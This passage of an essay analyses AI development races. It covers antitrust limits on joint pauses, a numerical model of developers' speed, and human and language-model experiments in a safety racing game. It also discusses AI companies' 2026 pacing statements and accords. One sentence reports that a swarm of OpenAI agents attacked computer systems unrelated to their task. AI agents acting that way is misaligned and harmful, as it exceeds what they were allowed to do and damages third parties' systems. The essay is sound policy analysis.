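- With an average delay of 1, waiting for proof is cheap enough that each firm prefers to wait. Neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With an average delay below about 0.56, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

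Developers that have little trust in each other may gain nothing from modestly better monitoring, and it could even prevent an agreement they could otherwise have reached.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

Companies in a price war would all gain if they kept their prices high, but each gains by cutting its own. Askell and colleagues use this example to point out that the public is often better off when companies fail to cooperate, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such cooperation. A joint slowdown could likewise let the leading developers spend less on research and protect their position.

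Some argue that companies can agree on safety and still compete on research and development. This argument works well for shared testing standards, but a pacing agreement limits the speed of research itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes common limits on the rate of AI progress and acknowledges that some of the necessary coordination is legally difficult without government support.

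The legal difficulty in the United States is the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without considering the reasons for them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into this category. He adds that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and consequences for defectors, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Firms that relied on the threat of a race to sustain a pause would need these features. Safety may not be a defense. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but that a developer's lawyers would still have good reason to advise against a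 pause.

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. But at intermediate hazards, a firm will not slow down on its own if it expects its rival to race.

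Others doubt the companies' motives. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Amodei had earlier answered such criticism by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies down (Fortune, 2026).

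Fudenberg and Koh's model can partly separate the profit motive for slowing down from the safety motive. In their example, if there were no hazard, each firm would get a payoff of 0.50 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so the firms would never slow down just to raise profits. But this result depends on the assumption that a firm's own progress helps it (α) more than its rival's progress hurts it (β). If new models mainly moved customers from one firm to another, β could exceed α, and the firms would then gain from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. A willingness to slow down together is therefore weak evidence of danger unless we know something about how the firms make their money. The model also leaves out customers, so it can't show whether the benefit of a slowdown to the firms outweighs the harm to everyone else.

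The model also leaves out newcomers. A third firm outside the agreement could pass the threshold and expose everyone to the hazard, so the agreement would have to either include every developer capable of reaching the threshold or keep them out of the field. The charge that such an agreement protects incumbents therefore has some merit, even if the incumbents are sincere.

A law could avoid part of the problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes several versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model proves to have dangerous capabilities, ranging from purely voluntary to legally required. Felstead considers the voluntary version legally safe but ineffective. He argues that if a statute required developers to stop at specified danger levels, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a statute would be a common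 rule that binds every developer, and it could cover newcomers as well.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI companies, though many wanted guidance from the authorities on what existing law allows. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

Public enforcement might also make cooperation more reliable. Karpf argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines, and that without this the companies would capture their monitors. Askell and colleagues compare a self-regulation program in the American chemicals industry with one in nuclear power. The nuclear program has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose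 meaningful penalties.

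## How large is the effect of racing, and what is the evidence?

A common rule would achieve a lot if rivalry causes most of the haste in AI development, but little if developers would hurry anyway. Nobody can observe the same industry with and without competition, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have assigned numerical values in a model and run experiments in which people and language models play simple racing games. AI companies' statements and actions in 2026 offer some further hints.

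### A race with numbers attached

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how fast three developers would go with and without a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the developer chooses one constant share for capability research.

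The hazard rate rises with capability and with the speed at which capability grows. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by about 64%. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, although it also spends longer there. A disaster at any developer destroys every developer's stake. If there is no disaster, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

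Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the hazard added up over the whole period. (A total hazard of H means a disaster probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so 75% is a total of 1.39.) If all N developers wait together, they gain V and lose only r, the monthly discount on future profits. A common rule should therefore keep slowing them down as long as V is greater than r. A developer that waits alone lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N, because its own work accounts for one Nth of the total. It loses r and also some of its chance at the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Multiplying through by N, a racing developer accepts another month only if

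V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5 and three developers, the right-hand side is 8.25% a month, 33 times the 0.25% that a common rule requires. The difference comes from the contest for the prize and from each developer ignoring the hazard its work imposes on the others. Gan removes each in turn.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of disaster |
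|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts the full hazard of its own work | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The contest's share of the effect depends on whether developers already count the full hazard of their own work. If they count only a third of it, removing the contest lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If they count all of it, removing the contest lowers the probability from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The share is larger in the first case because a developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

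Restraint by a single developer achieves much less. If one developer alone drops to the common-rule share of 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the probability of disaster falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the common rule's. The probability also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four, although in this model, unlike that of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, each new developer brings its own computing power.

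Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also advances everyone's work, so each takes into account all the hazard its research adds. As a result, developers slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. Real releases are delayed and leave some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

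The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan chose κ to make it the equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to spend half their computing power on research, and what a common rule would then change. It isn't evidence that competition makes them spend that much. If the probability of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest's share of the reduction is 69% or 20%, depending on the order.

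The model doesn't fit some inputs at all. When the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, delay is worth so little that impatience and the uncounted hazard push developers past the 50% share even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%. Those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but they leave open whether the real industry is in the range where the model works. The model also doesn't fit when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because each month at a high level of capability is then so dangerous that hurrying through it can reduce the exposure.

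The common rule in the table is close to a halt, at about one eight-hundredth of the racing share. It maximizes the developers' joint payoff as Gan defines it, which excludes income from customers along the way and everything the public gains or loses. If the rule may delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the probability of disaster is at least 47%.

### People playing the race

Experiments can test how players respond to a rival, which Gan has to assume. The main experiment builds on an evolutionary game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In an evolutionary game, players copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating an equilibrium, and the researcher works out which strategies spread through the population.

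In this game, two developers need W rounds of work to win a prize B. A Safe developer pays a small cost each round, while an Unsafe one skips it and works s times as fast. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability p, and the risk is proportionally smaller if it plays Unsafe only some of the time. The setback doesn't harm the rival, although Han and colleagues report the same results when the players share it.

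Suppose the prize is large and close, so that other earnings hardly matter. Two Safe developers each earn B/2W per round. Two Unsafe developers finish sooner and each earn (1 − p)sB/2W on average. They would therefore do better if both were Safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

But an Unsafe developer beats a Safe one and takes the whole prize, earning (1 − p)sB/W while the loser gets nothing. For a developer equally likely to meet either type, Safe pays B/4W and Unsafe pays 3(1 − p)sB/4W. Safe play spreads only when

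p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are a 33% and a 78% risk of a setback. Between them, players would be better off if everyone were Safe, but Unsafe play spreads. Han and colleagues argue that, in a short race, regulation helps only in this "dilemma zone". At lower risks, players gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, and at higher risks, Safe play spreads without regulation. When the prize is far away, earnings along the way matter more and Safe strategies do better.

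Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this game online, each acting as a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. A winner who had always played Unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk, and a winner's loss never hurt the other player.

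The expected points for players who never change their choice are as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90% the game is a stag hunt, with two equilibria.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted more Safe play at 90% risk than at 60%, but participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A 10% group, added later, chose it 64% of the time. Part of the explanation is that the game has the same two equilibria at 60% and 90%, so players at the higher risk still have a reason to answer Unsafe play with Unsafe play. But by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's inequality, to choose Safe, a player at 60% needs to be about 68% sure that the rival will too,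 while a player at 90% needs to be only 3% sure. People who weighed the risk this way would have behaved very differently in the two groups.

The prediction still fails when players can copy their rival's last move. A player who plays Unsafe once and then copies will beat one who always plays Safe by half a step, so always playing Safe is no longer an equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start Safe and then copy. When players strongly favor the strategies with the highest payoffs, the evolutionary model therefore predicts that nearly everyone plays Unsafe at 60% and almost nobody does at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match their data only by assuming that people have a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often choose at random.

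The other preregistered hypothesis also failed. Participants had first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very risky one, and their choices did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

The positive findings come from exploratory analysis, mostly of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. In a second analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057).

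The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This difference is statistically significant if the regression includes the participant's first choice (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). After participants' own Unsafe moves, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

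The experiment supports the assumption that people respond to a rival's risk-taking. It can't show how much risk competition adds, because every participant had a rival. It also leaves out the harm to others that distinguishes an AI race from an ordinary contest.

### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but a rival's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, was a poor predictor of the model's. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe 33% of the time. It did so almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, following the payoff table more closely than people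 did.

Instructions also had a large effect. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models given this test.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and simulated companies of this kind can't yet substitute for human players, let alone real developers.

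### What AI companies did in 2026

Real developers have more at stake than £2, but researchers cannot assign them to experimental conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop together. The following month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

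The models lead us to expect this from developers that would slow down together but not alone. It is weak evidence, though, because a company that wanted to keep going would also have reason to blame its rivals. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa suspected this motive behind Anthropic's June proposal. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That explanation fits the employees less well, since they signed as individuals.

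Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. In his September essay, Amodei argued for pacing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, whatever its rivals did, but he left limits on the rate of progress to agreement among companies, with government support.

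By November the evaluators had started work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require such evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Anthropic's choice to act alone on monitoring but only jointly on speed fits Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which firms may gain from making their progress visible but lose by slowing down alone. The choice would also make sense if evaluators took up little of the company's time. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much time the evaluators take.

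Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice spreads because recruits, customers and the press reward it. Most of the race models leave this out. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in it. If this is common, one developer's restraint could achieve more than the 27% in Gan's model. The evidence so far is his own account, and it concerns practices that rivals can copy without slowing down much. He accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is real, and that a leading company also speeds up the field.

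On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

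Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because in the model each developer can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could still lower the risk. If audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing developers would raise capability research to 75%, but the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. This is slightly lower than the 57% that one developer achieves by almost stopping. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability would be 4.1%.

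Later events will not settle whether Gan is right. If AI progress stays fast, the reason could be the contest for the prize, developers seeing little danger, or AI having become better at research. If progress slows, possible causes include the accord, a shortage of chips, and caution after the OpenAI incident. Models with two equilibria are even harder to test this way, because they allow for both racing and pacing.

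### Does talk of a race encourage one?

Fernández Domingos and Han cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* for the concern that describing AI development as a race can undermine cooperation. This could happen in a stag hunt, where constant talk of an unavoidable race would make each developer less confident that its rival will be careful. Both would then rush, which would make the talk appear correct.

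The experiments don't settle the matter. All of Fernández Domingos and Han's participants read that they were competing for "technological supremacy", so there was no comparison group that read a neutral description. Pham and colleagues presented the same rules in eight stories, and the Unsafe rate of the model they tested varied from 0% to about 33%. The rate was 0% for the story about technology, and in any case the model failed the accompanying comprehension test.

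One reply is that rhetoric can start a race only where developers would otherwise have been careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers rush whatever they expect their rivals to do, so avoiding the word "race" would not slow them down. Where expectations do matter, talking openly about the pressure to rush can also help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A developer that reads the statement learns that its rivals feel pressed to rush, but also that many of their employees want the option of slowing down together.
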